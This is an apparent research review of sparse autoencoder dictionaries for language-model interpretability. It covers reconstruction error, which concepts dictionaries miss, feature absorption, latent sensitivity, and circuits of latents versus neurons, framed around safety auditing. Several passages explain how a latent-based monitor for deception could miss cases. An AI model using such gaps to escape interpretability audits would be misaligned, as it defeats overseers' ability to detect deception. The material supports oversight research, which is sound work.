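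Training also used a Matryoshka loss, which requires the first few thousand latents to give a usable reconstruction by themselves, and requires the same of successively larger sets that include them, up to the full dictionary. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, this helps with feature absorption, a fault in which a specific latent takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover. The loss affects which latents the dictionary learns, and there is no particular reason why it should remove the reconstruction error.

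The number of active latents has barely changed since 2024. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) lists the targets for Gemma Scope 2 as 10–20 active latents per token in the sparsest dictionaries, 30–60 in the middle group and 60–150 in the densest. The Gemma Scope 2 announcement recommends about 262,000 latents with 30–60 active for most purposes. That dictionary is much smaller than the largest one Gao and colleagues trained, and it uses the same kind of sparse sum with about the same number of terms, so we would expect the floor they found to appear here too. But their fits come from 2024 dictionaries, and it is not yet known whether the floor is the same height in Gemma 3.

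The floor may also depend on what text the dictionary has to cover. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that dictionaries for Gemma 2 that specialise in a single domain explained about 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope's at every level of sparsity, and recovered more of the loss. So the same method can learn at least part of what a general dictionary leaves out, if the dictionary's latents don't also have to cover everything else. This helps an auditor who knows which domain to worry about, but is less useful for a search that has to cover all inputs.

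### Predicting the error from the activation

The size of the error doesn't tell us what it contains. The closest look at this is by Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. By "dark matter" they mean the unexplained part of the activations. (Other researchers use the phrase for features too rare for a dictionary to find, which is a separate problem.)

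The study covered 329 published dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. It used 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection. It excluded the first 200 tokens of each passage, where activations are easier to rebuild, which left about 247,000 activations. Predictions were fitted on 150,000 of these and tested on the other 97,000.

They began with the length of the error. Given only the activation $x$, can one tell how badly the dictionary will do? They looked for a single vector $a$ such that $a \cdot x$ comes as close as possible to the squared length of the error, $\lVert e \rVert^2$. In the middle layers this simple formula accounted for roughly 80 to 95% of the variation, though it did much worse in the first and last few layers. It also beat the obvious alternatives, such as the length of the activation, the number of active latents and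 the model's own loss. (In the first few layers, knowing which token it was worked better.)

We would expect this if the error consists largely of features that the dictionary hasn't learned. Suppose the dictionary lacks two features, with unit directions $y_1$ and $y_2$ at right angles, and that the first always has strength 2 when it is on and the second always has strength 3. The squared error is 4 when only the first is on, 9 when only the second is on, and 13 when both are. If $a = 2y_1 + 3y_2$, then $a \cdot x$ takes the same values, provided the other features in $x$ are at right angles to these two. The prediction is only approximate if the strengths vary or the directions overlap a little.

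The length of the error $e(x)$ is easier to predict than the vector itself. To predict the vector, Engels and colleagues fitted a matrix $B$ so that $Bx$ comes as close as possible to $e(x)$. This accounted for between 15 and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the dictionary, and for less in dictionaries with more latents or more active latents.

Suppose a dictionary for three-dimensional activations has latents along only the first two axes. The third coordinate always ends up in the error, so a matrix that copies that coordinate and deletes the others predicts the error perfectly. With the sparsity penalty in the earlier example ($\lambda = 2$), by contrast, each coordinate loses everything up to 1 and exactly 1 beyond that. A coordinate of 0.5 has an error of 0.5, but coordinates of 3 and 30 both have an error of 1. No matrix can reproduce this, because doubling a matrix's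 input always doubles its output.

Engels and colleagues split the error, $e(x)$, into a linear part, $Bx$, and a nonlinear part, $e(x) - Bx$, and tracked each as the dictionaries grew. At layer 12 of the 2B Gemma model and layer 20 of the 9B model, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as long as the number of active latents did, so almost all of the reduction in error came from the linear part.

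Suppose a small dictionary leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, with 15 points linear, meaning a matrix can predict them, and 15 points nonlinear. A larger dictionary leaves 22%, with 7 points linear and 15 nonlinear. The share of the error that a matrix can predict has fallen from 50% to 32%. In the real dictionaries, too, the error becomes both smaller and less predictable as dictionary size increases.

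This suggests that widening a dictionary adds missing features but leaves part of the error unchanged. When Engels and colleagues extrapolated the curves for layer 20 of the 9B model, the total error leveled off above the nonlinear part, so some linear error would also remain in an arbitrarily large dictionary. But at layers 5 and 19 of the smaller model and layers 9 and 31 of the larger one, the nonlinear part declined somewhat as dictionaries grew. There were too few dictionaries at those layers to say by how much.

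Larger dictionaries also mostly had high error on the same tokens as small ones, and multiplying a small dictionary's squared error on a token by a constant predicted the larger dictionary's squared error fairly well. An auditor therefore can't count on a second, larger dictionary to cover the places where the first one failed.

### Does the split mean anything?

Engels and colleagues explain these patterns with a model of what the error contains. If the dictionary has learned the $m$ most common features, then

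$$e(x) = \sum_{i > m} w_i y_i + \mathrm{Dense}(x) + \mathrm{Introduced}(x)$$

The sum covers features the dictionary hasn't learned, each with a direction $y_i$ and a strength $w_i$. $\mathrm{Dense}(x)$ is anything in the activation that isn't a sparse sum of directions, such as noise. $\mathrm{Introduced}(x)$ is the error the dictionary makes on features it has learned, such as a wrong strength or a latent whose direction is slightly off. They suspect that the linear part of the error is mostly unlearned features plus the dense component, and that the nonlinear part is mostly introduced error.

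If so, a new dictionary should find it easier to learn from the linear part of the error. They took a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 latents, whose linear and nonlinear errors were about the same size, and trained a new dictionary on each part. The dictionary trained on linear error left 54% of its variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the one trained on nonlinear error. In an automatic test of readability, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each latent and then used it to predict where the latent fires. The linear dictionary scored about 5 percentage points higher.

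Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are small. A second dictionary reconstructed 41% of the variance in the nonlinear part, with latents nearly as interpretable as the others. One might expect it to reconstruct almost none if the nonlinear part were just an artifact of the first dictionary. Either the introduced error has a lot of regular structure, or the nonlinear part also contains some real features.

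The encoder's imprecision explains little of the nonlinear part of an SAE's error. An encoder estimates all the latents in one step, which is quick but imprecise. Engels and colleagues replaced it with gradient pursuit, a slower algorithm that picks latents one after another to bring the rebuilt vector closer to the original. With the same latent directions and the same number of active latents, this reduced the unexplained variance by 3–5% but barely changed the nonlinear part. If the SAE introduces the nonlinear error, most of it must therefore come from the latents' directions or from the sparsity limit.

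The method has been hard to validate because nobody knows the true features of a language model. To get around this, Engels and colleagues treated a dictionary's output as if it were the real activation. They could then delete latents and add known amounts of noise to the activation, to imitate the dense component, or to its reconstruction, to imitate introduced error. Their estimates tracked the two kinds of noise well, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.90. When they repeated the test with 100,000 random directions in place of real latents, it failed even without noise. The split therefore relies on features being arranged somewhat like the latents, which is part of what researchers want to find out.

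For an auditor, it matters more that the model's predictions depend on both parts of the error, whatever the nonlinear part is. Adding either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the reconstructed activation reduced the extra loss roughly in proportion to that part's size, though the linear part perhaps helped slightly more than its share.

### Is the error worse than random noise?

To judge how much an SAE error of a given size should affect a model's predictions, Wes Gurnee compared SAE errors with random ones in GPT-2 small in early 2024. He replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. He then replaced the activation with a random vector exactly as far from the original. The reconstruction changed the predictions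 about two to four and a half times as much as the random vector.

Sparse autoencoder errors do several times as much damage as random errors of the same size. This could be because the dictionary is missing the directions that the model relies on, which would be alarming, but it could also be because random errors do unusually little damage. A random vector in 768 dimensions points a little in every direction, including many in which real activations hardly vary, and the model might well be insensitive to those.

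Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) used a more realistic comparison in a related experiment. They generated random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and pushed a real activation towards one of these or towards another real activation. Pushing towards a real one changed the output with a smaller push. They also found that each real activation sits on a plateau, where small changes in any direction make little difference to the output.

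Their comparison had a flaw of its own, which Heimersheim later found with a co-author. Moving from activation $x$ towards activation $x'$ means adding a multiple of $x' - x$, and this subtracts part of $x$ itself. Deleting what is already there affects the model more than adding something new. So Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, took the difference between two other activations, $x_1 - x_2$, and left the original out of it. If activations are sums of features, then

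$$x_1 - x_2 \approx \sum_i \big[f_i(x_1) - f_i(x_2)\big]\, d_i$$

This is a mixture of real feature directions with nothing in it aimed at the current activation.

Most of the gap disappeared with this baseline. On about 2 million tokens, Lee and Heimersheim confirmed that SAE errors changed the predictions much more than vectors of the same length in uniformly random directions, but mixtures of real activations changed them about as much as the SAE errors. The match was close at layer 6 but varied considerably at other layers, and they did not explain why. Heimersheim wrote in a note added to the earlier post that he had become less confident in its results on sensitive directions.

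Given the reply, SAE errors no longer look like a special kind of damage, but they are still about as disruptive as adding the same amount of real content from elsewhere. They therefore can't be dismissed as background noise with little effect on the model.

The same paper shows that a dictionary can preserve a model's behaviour well while reconstructing its activations badly. End-to-end SAEs are trained to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations. Their error vectors are often long, but moving the activation along them changes the predictions very little at first, and then the effect rises steeply. Training apparently pushed the error into directions where only large changes affect the predictions much. An auditor who looked only at the loss would not see how much of the activation such a dictionary leaves out.

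### Information that only the error holds

Two lines of work suggest that the autoencoder's error carries information about the text that the latents lack, which it shouldn't if it were only damage.

*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (2026) studies membership inference, a privacy attack that tries to work out whether a given document was used in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of documents. The researchers split each activation into its rebuilt version and the error, and trained a detector on each. Rebuilding the activation weakened the evidence of membership, but detectors trained on the error recovered much of what was lost. They outperformed detectors trained on the rebuilt activation in all ten combinations of model and dictionary tested, across six architecture families. Differences in vector length, document length or the words in the documents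 did not explain this advantage.

The result shows that information can remain in a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error in a form that a simple detector can pick up. Someone who deletes every suspicious latent may therefore leave the evidence in the error. However, the trace of having seen a document may be faint and spread over many directions, so the result doesn't show that the error could contain an entire behaviour.

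*Feature Drift* (2026) found that dictionaries trained on a base model reconstructed the activations of its chat version about as well as those of the base model. This is some evidence against the general explanation that fine-tuning makes a dictionary out of date. Existing latents activated on different inputs after fine-tuning, and some had begun to respond to harmful instructions and help produce refusals. The two papers don't conflict, because the error can stay the same size after fine-tuning and still pick up a small amount of new information, which would barely affect an average over all the variance.

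The other evidence comes from exploratory experiments on grammar in Gemma 2 2B. The task uses phrases such as "The girl that the assistants hate", where the next verb must agree with "girl", not the nearer "assistants". Researchers replaced the errors at the last word, in all but the last two layers, with their averages over the whole dataset. The model kept only about 13% of its preference for the right verb. When they then restored the 25 most important latents at layer 18 or 19 to their normal values, about 75 to 85% of the preference returned.

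A natural reading is that earlier layers contain partial computations of the subject's number, which the dictionaries don't capture until they appear as ordinary latents around layer 18. Swapping in the errors from a sentence with the opposite number pushed the model towards the wrong verb. This is hard to explain unless the errors carry something specific to the sentence, so removing them probably does more than put the model into an unfamiliar state in which it computes everything badly. The experiments covered one grammatical task, and only prompts on which the model was already confident, about a third of the total. They show that errors can matter a great deal to a behaviour, which is why researchers who build circuits out of latents usually add error nodes.

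### What the remainder is made of

Some of the remainder is certainly features that the dictionary hasn't learned. For the Gemma dictionaries with about 16,000 latents, the linear half of the error is a reasonable upper estimate of their share, since it also includes some of the dense component. The share should be smaller in larger dictionaries. According to the formula for GPT-4, a dictionary of 16 million latents with 32 active leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and adding latents without limit would remove only a third of that. With 128 active, it would remove about a quarter of the unexplained variance. Even these figures may overstate the share due to unlearned features, because extra latents reduce the error somewhat whether or not they match anything in the model.

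Errors introduced by the SAE itself are harder to identify. Shrinkage and poorly chosen latent activations account for little in recent dictionaries. Gemma Scope's reconstructed activations are about 10% too short, and gradient pursuit recovers only a few per cent of the missing variance. Shrinkage doesn't explain the linearly predictable part of the error either, because that part would then point the same way as the activation, and the cosine similarity between them is only about 0.5. The remaining possibility is that latents point in slightly wrong directions, or that one latent stands in for several related features, which would produce errors that no encoder could repair.

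The rest would be structure that a short sum of directions can't express, or can express only very inefficiently. There is independent evidence that some such structure exists. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes artificial activations built by adding up latents, with the statistics and geometry of the sum matched to those of real activations. These resembled real activations more closely than cruder mixtures did, but they lacked the plateaus that surround real ones. So the model's behavior depends on something about how latents combine that a list of active latents doesn't capture.

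Some representations are also known to need more than one dimension, such as the circular ones that Engels and co-authors had earlier found in Mistral and Llama models. If a model places the days of the week around a circle, and the dictionary has one latent for each day but only one can be active at a time, a point halfway between two days has an error 43% as long as the vector itself. A second active latent would remove that error, but it would count toward the same small limit as the latents for everything else on the token. With dozens of such representations active at once, a limit of about 50 latents forces the dictionary to drop something. This fits the finding that both the floor and the nonlinear part fall when more latents may be active.

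For large dictionaries, unlearned features probably account for less of the missing variance than introduced error and inexpressible structure combined, though current methods can't measure the exact proportions. Variance is still a poor guide to whether the dictionary lacks a feature an auditor is looking for, because rare features contribute so little to it. A feature that is active on one token in a million, and is then as strong as a typical centred activation, accounts for about a millionth of the variance. If the dictionary missed a thousand such features, the FVU would rise by a tenth of a percentage point.

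## Which concepts does a dictionary miss?

A dictionary can reconstruct an activation well and still have no latent for a concept that an auditor cares about. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State. The sum of their directions may be close to the activation for New York City, so the reconstruction error would be small. But an auditor reading the list of latents would find no entry for New York City.

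Explained variance is a poor guide to which concepts a dictionary misses. The clearest evidence comes from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), in which Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov trained dictionaries on synthetic data built from a known set of features. Three of the four SAE designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. SAEs may do better on real activations.

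The usual scores for individual latents are not much better at showing which concepts a dictionary misses. On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained dictionaries with versions in which either the latents' directions or their activation patterns stayed fixed at random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained ones, and were similarly close on tests of predicting and editing concepts. Learning which concepts a dictionary covers requires starting from a list of concepts and looking for each one.

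### Looking for known concepts

Templeton and colleagues tested which concepts had latents in dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the last token. Sonnet described what each latent responds to, and a human rater judged whether the description treated the concept, or some part of it, as most important. A latent described as responding to mid-20th-century physicists such as Feynman did not count, but one described as responding to mid-20th-century physicists, especially Feynman, just barely did.

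Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, and could name tens of streets in many of them. But in their largest dictionary, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. London has 32 boroughs, so the search found no latent for about 13 of them. The true share may be slightly higher, because the search would miss a borough's latent if it ranked outside the top five on the token examined or fired one token later.

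They then looked at what determines whether a concept gets a latent, using 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts with a single unambiguous name and counted how often the name appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data. The count is rough because, for example, a search for "lead" finds the verb as well as the metal. Elements that appeared often almost always had latents, and those that appeared rarely or never did not. The other categories showed the same pattern, with roughly the same frequency cut-off.

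The cut-off depended on the number of live latents, meaning those that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. If $N$ is that number, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent at a frequency slightly below

$$f_{50} \approx \frac{1}{N}$$

Combining this rule with the share of dead latents in each dictionary gives:

| Latents in the dictionary | Share dead | Live latents | Frequency for an even chance |
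| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | About 1 in 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | About 1 in 3 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | About 1 in 12 million tokens |

When the researchers divided out the number of live latents, the curves for all three dictionaries nearly coincided. The chance that a concept had a latent rose along an S-shaped curve as the concept became more common. At a frequency of 1 in 12 million, half of the concepts are still missing, so coverage can't be considered safe at that point.

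If the rule continues to hold, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents, 83 times as many as the largest one had. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn a concept, the training data must also grow 83-fold. Compute grows with the product of the two, so training would take about 7,000 times as much compute as it did for the largest dictionary. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, and that finding them all with current methods would take much more compute than training the model itself.

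The rule may come from Zipf's law, though the paper presents this only as a guess. Under Zipf's law, the $n$th most common item in a collection has a frequency roughly proportional to $1/n$. If a dictionary learns the $N$ most common concepts, the rarest of them then has a frequency roughly proportional to $1/N$.

The exact numbers deserve some caution. The count of dead latents may include some that are merely rare, since a latent that fires only on a concept found once in 12 million tokens has about a 43% chance of never firing in a sample of 10 million. More importantly, the test concepts all have names that a computer can count, whereas deceiving a user has no such name, and it's unclear what its frequency would mean. A model might represent deception in general, which is common in fiction and news, or something much narrower, such as giving a developer a false account of its own reasoning.

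It was also unclear whether a concept's rarity mattered in Sonnet's training data or in the dictionaries', because the two were so similar that a concept rare in one was rare in the other. Sonnet may have represented rare concepts only weakly, or the dictionaries may have had too few examples to learn them. The second problem would be easier for an auditor to fix, because a dictionary's training data is easy to change.

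### Concepts spread over several latents

Templeton and colleagues caution that a concept without its own latent may still be present in the rebuilt activation, because several latents can express it together. They give New York City as an example. Similarly, a dictionary without a latent for one London borough might have latents for outer London, local government and a particular football club, which together leave little doubt about the place.

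*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) measures how much such groups can help, using synthetic data with overlapping concepts. It scores each latent or group by F1, which combines how often the concept is present when the latent or group fires with how often the latent or group fires when the concept is present. For a concept that overlapped with one other, the best single latent scored 0.71 and a group of four scored 0.93. For a concept that overlapped with three others, the best single latent scored 0.28 and a group of five scored 0.63, which still leaves many errors.

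This is reassuring if the auditor already has a concept in mind and examples to test it on, but it doesn't help much if the auditor is reading through the whole list of latents. Twelve million live latents make 72 trillion pairs, and each latent in a worrying pair might look harmless alone. Dictionaries were supposed to remove this difficulty, which the neuron basis also has.

### Olah's argument about rare features

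In a July 2024 update from Anthropic, Olah argued that most of a model's features may be too rare for anyone to find. He called these features "dark matter", a phrase that Engels and colleagues later applied to reconstruction error.

His argument begins with San Francisco. The largest dictionary had latents for some of the city's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about street intersections and small coffee shops. Each neighbourhood presumably contains at least a hundred such places, which suggests there are at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary had found, each correspondingly rarer. Similarly, Claude could say who Olah was, but the dictionary was far from having a "Chris Olah" latent. Models may also have features for individual passages they have memorised, which could be very numerous and extremely rare.

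Olah compared dictionary learning to a telescope. Better telescopes show fainter stars, but a large part of the sky may stay out of reach. He left open whether a much more efficient method could change this.

I think the weak step is inferring how many features a model has from what it can answer. Claude could represent a coffee shop by combining its neighbourhood, its type of business and the words in its name, without a direction reserved for that shop. The number of features could therefore be far smaller than the number of things the model can talk about. Nobody has a good estimate of the number of features. Templeton and colleagues wrote that they had none for Sonnet, and weren't sure that "all the features" was the right way to think about the problem.

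Olah also noted that rare features matter less, which is true of average performance but not of the worst case that a safety audit has to cover.

### Latents that stay silent on their own concept

Even a latent with the right label may fail to fire on some of the cases its label describes. One cause is feature absorption, which *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) traced to the sparsity penalty.

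Absorption occurs when one concept implies another. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, gives the example that every pig is a mammal. Ideally, a "mammal" latent and a "pig" latent would both fire on pigs, but training favours a latent for "pig" and a latent for "mammal except pig".

Suppose the model represents "mammal" and "pig" by directions $u$ and $v$, both of length 1 and at right angles, so that the activation for a pig is $u + v$. With one latent for each direction, both fire at strength 1 on a pig and the sparsity penalty is $2\lambda$. If the second latent's direction is instead $u + v$, which has length $\sqrt{2}$, that latent can reconstruct the pig's activation alone, for a penalty of $1.41\lambda$. The "mammal" latent must then be off for pigs, so its encoder can compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot x - v \cdot x)$, which is 1 for other mammals and 0 for pigs.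 Reconstruction is perfect either way, so the training loss is lower when the "mammal" latent doesn't fire on pigs.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four synthetic features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with exactly four latents. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently. But when the second feature occurred only alongside the first, the latent for the first feature did not activate on inputs that contained both. The first feature was present in 25% of inputs and the second in 5%, so the latent missed a fifth of its feature's occurrences, even though the dictionary had enough latents and the feature directions didn't overlap.

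Researchers looked for the same thing in real models using spelling, where the right answer is always known. A Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B has a latent that fires on tokens starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short". Another latent fires on variants of "short" and carries a small component of the "starts with S" direction. That component is about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so the two contribute about equally along that direction. Deleting the "short" latent badly damaged the model's ability to give the first letter, but deleting it without its "starts with S" component had no significant effect. The dictionary therefore did contain the information that "short" starts with S, but in a latent labeled for the word "short", which someone looking for first letters wouldn't check.

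The researchers found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably understates the problem. It counts a case only if the main latents don't fire at all and one other latent clearly dominates, so it misses cases where the main latents fire too weakly or where several other latents jointly represent the concept.

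An auditor who reads every latent may be able to tolerate this, since the absorbing latent is on the list too. But a monitor that watches only one "deception" latent could miss exactly the kinds of deception that are common enough to have their own latents.

### How often do latents fail to fire?

A latent has low sensitivity if it often fails to fire on text similar to what normally activates it. Absorption is one cause. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured sensitivity for thousands of latents in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each latent, they collected 15 passages that activated it, had a language model write 10 similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages also activated it.

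In dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000 latents, and between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. Some latents that looked interpretable from their examples were much less sensitive than average. Among 1,347 latents in a million-latent dictionary that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 (about 6%) fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 (about 2%) fired on at most a fifth.

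To check whether the new passages were poor imitations, human judges compared some of them with the originals without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves.

These figures probably make the dictionaries look better than they are. The test excluded latents with fewer than 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens, and those that stopped firing when the researchers shortened their examples. This removed 79% of latents in the million-latent dictionaries. The test therefore provides no evidence about rare latents, which are the reason for building a large dictionary.

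Sensitivity fell with width in all seven SAE designs that Tian and colleagues tried, including Matryoshka SAEs, which were designed to scale better. Widening a dictionary therefore adds rarer concepts but makes the average latent less reliable. Allowing more active latents per token raised sensitivity but made the description less sparse.

The gaps are much larger when the test starts from a latent's label instead of its examples. In the same July 2024 update from Anthropic, Nicholas Turner and two colleagues had Claude rate 160,000 short passages for their relevance to concepts behind latents that Templeton and colleagues had showcased. The latents for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions did not fire on most of the passages that Claude rated highly relevant. For example, Claude gave 10 out of 10 to a passage on why nerve fibres fail to grow through scar tissue,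 but the brain-science latent did not fire anywhere in it.

The two results are consistent if the labels are too broad. A latent can respond reliably to one sort of writing about brains and not to the rest of neuroscience. Turner and colleagues found other latents that covered some of the missed passages, including one that fires close to the word "brain", but they couldn't find a group of interpretable latents that covered all clear instances of a concept. They acknowledged that, in the worst case, the dictionary had failed to capture much of what Sonnet represented about important topics.

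### Training on the text that matters

If a concept is missing because it is rare in the SAE's training data, one can add more text about it. Anthropic researchers reported trying this for biological weapons in September 2024. Even the 34-million-latent dictionary had few latents specific to that topic, and the most relevant ones responded more broadly to resources for making dangerous or illegal things, such as bombs and recreational drugs. After the researchers added synthetic text about bioweapons to the training data, the most important latent for predicting harmful biology prompts concerned modifying pathogens, and another important one concerned spreading viral particles.

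Sonnet was the same model throughout, so at least some of the latents were missing because of the SAE's training data. This is the more hopeful answer to the question the frequency survey left open. But the report is short and informal, and it gives no count of the bioweapons concepts the new dictionary still lacked.

The frequency rule suggests that training a dictionary on a single field could make rare concepts much easier to capture. If a concept appears once in a billion tokens, always within a field that makes up one token in 10,000, it appears once in every 100,000 tokens of that field. If the rule carries over, a dictionary trained only on that field would need about 100,000 live latents, instead of a billion, for an even chance of including the concept.

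Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, turned this into a method. They start with a small seed of text on the chosen subject, retrieve similar text from a large corpus, and continue training a general dictionary on the result. For physics, a seed of 9,200 tokens grew to 13.9 million. The specialised dictionary's latents promoted a larger share of the rare words in physics papers than those of a dictionary trained further on general text.

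They also changed the training loss, because minimising the average error still favours common concepts. Their version replaces the average of the losses $L_1, \dots, L_n$ on individual examples with

$$\frac{1}{t} \ln\left(\frac{1}{n} \sum_i e^{t L_i}\right)$$

A large $t$ gives most of the weight to the worst cases. With two losses of 1 and 9, the ordinary average is 5, but the formula gives 8.3 at $t = 1$ and approaches 9 as $t$ grows. In a very small test model, it reduced the largest errors and slightly raised the average error. The latents also became broader, which helps detect rare concepts but gives less precise control over them.

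In a practical test, Muhamed and colleagues used a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies. Its training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so it had learned to rely on gender. They removed latents linked to gender and measured accuracy on whichever combination of gender and profession did worst. Accuracy was 76.0% with the general dictionary and 88.5% with the specialised one. When they retrained the classifier after removing the latents, most of this advantage disappeared, with accuracies of 89.0% and 89.5%.

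The medical dictionaries in *Resurrecting the Salmon* are a more extreme version, trained only on about 195,000 medical questions and answers. They explained more variance and had latents for concepts such as infectious mononucleosis and disorders of taste. For comparison, the paper lists Gemma Scope latents, including ones for the word "often" and for the articles "a" and "an". The medical dictionaries also left less linearly predictable error, which suggests that they missed fewer features.

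*Resurrecting the Salmon* concludes that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires, but its evidence does not fully support this. Better reconstruction is encouraging, but in a synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, reconstruction was good even though more than 90% of the features were missing. A more direct check would be to take a list of diseases the model can describe and survey the dictionary for them, as was done for London boroughs.

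Sometimes a dictionary's training data lacks a whole kind of text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* cites work by Kissane and colleagues in 2024, in which dictionaries trained on ordinary pretraining text had no latents for a chat model's refusals, while dictionaries trained on chat data did. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries were also trained without chat-formatted text. If people mostly use a model through chat, an auditor can easily close this gap by adding chat text to the dictionary's training data.

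Muhamed and colleagues list as a limitation that their method depends on seed data, since an unrepresentative seed can lead to a dictionary that lacks the relevant concepts. Someone worried about bioweapons can write or collect seed examples, but nobody can do that for a behaviour they haven't thought of.

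## Do neurons explain behaviour as compactly as dictionary latents?

An auditor worried about one behaviour, such as dangerous medical advice, may not need to read every unit in the model. If a few hundred units produce the behaviour, finding and reading those would be enough. The number needed depends on the kind of unit. Early comparisons strongly favoured dictionary latents, but in 2026 Arora and colleagues found that neurons do about as well if one reads them at the right place in the MLP block and uses a better method to find the important ones.

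### The case for dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues checked whether the latents they found in Claude 3 Sonnet were just copies of neurons. For 82% of the latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3, so a linear prediction from the best-matching neuron accounts for at most 9% of the variation in the latent. Randomly chosen latents were also easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons.

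So most latents aren't single neurons. But a latent in the residual stream can draw on many neurons in many layers, and this test compared each latent with one neuron at a time. The test didn't measure how many neurons are needed to explain a behaviour.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested that more directly. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They then split the activation at each of these places and token positions into the SAE's reconstruction and an error vector, and treated each latent and each whole error vector as a node. The reconstruction and error add up exactly to the original activation, so the model's outputs don't change. The error accounted for 1–15% of the variance.

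Their main test was subject-verb agreement. The model reads "The parents", for example, and must prefer "are" to "is". Each sentence has a twin in which the subject has the other grammatical number. The effect of a node is the change in the model's preference, $m$, when one replaces the node's activation $v$ with its value $v'$ on the twin. Running the model separately for every node would take too long, so one can estimate the effect from the gradient:

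$$\text{effect} \approx (v' - v)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

If a latent's activation is 2 on the original sentence and 0 on its twin, and the preference for "are" rises by 0.5 per unit of activation, the estimated effect is −1. This estimate can be wrong if the gradient changes a lot between the two values, so Marks and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten points between them, a method called integrated gradients. The nodes with the largest effects form the circuit.

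They scored the circuits in two ways. Circuit faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour survives when one ablates every node outside the circuit $C$, here by fixing it at its average activation:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the preference of the normal model and $m(\varnothing)$ is the preference with every node ablated. A perfect score is 1. Circuit completeness applies the same formula to everything outside the circuit to measure how much of the behaviour remains without the circuit, so a perfect score is 0.

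Both scores are necessary because models can have backups. Suppose either of two neurons is enough to produce the right verb. A circuit with only one of them has a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1, the worst possible, because the other neuron still produces the right verb when the circuit is removed. A circuit with both neurons has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

This sense of "complete" is very different from the one that applies to the neuron basis. A circuit of 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B could have perfect completeness for subject-verb agreement even if the auditor has read none of the other 458,552 neurons.

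The scores are also averages over inputs. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on each of two sentences, and 0 on each when everything is ablated. A circuit that gives 8 on one sentence and 0 on the other has a faithfulness of 1, even though it fails on the second sentence. This may not matter much for grammar, but a safety audit has to account for the worst case.

The latents did far better than the neurons on these scores. With latents, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. Ablating a few nodes removed the ability, even with every error node left in place, but it took hundreds of neurons to do the same.

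People also found the latents easier to read. Marks and colleagues recruited raters from a Slack channel for machine learning researchers interested in alignment, and asked them to score units from 0 to 100 for interpretability:

| How the researchers chose the units | Neurons | Latents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Most important for subject-verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Most important for guessing professions | 36.0 | 81.5 |

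The last row comes from the biography classifier that Muhamed and colleagues later used to test their specialised dictionaries. Marks and colleagues found a circuit of 67 latents in the classifier, and a person judged 55 of them irrelevant to someone's profession, mostly because they related to gender. Removing those 55 raised accuracy on the worst-served group from 24.4% to 76.0%. The researchers could not do the same with neurons because they could interpret essentially none of them. Instead, they picked the 55 neurons that contributed most to guessing gender, using labelled data that the person judging the latents did not have. Removing these neurons raised accuracy only to 41.5%.

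One of two problems with the comparison is how it counts error nodes. A neuron is one number, while an error node in this model is a vector of 512 numbers that nobody can interpret, yet each counts as one node. Marks and colleagues acknowledged that this was unfair and repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely damaged the model and limited how well any circuit could perform. Removing those in the MLP and attention outputs did less harm.

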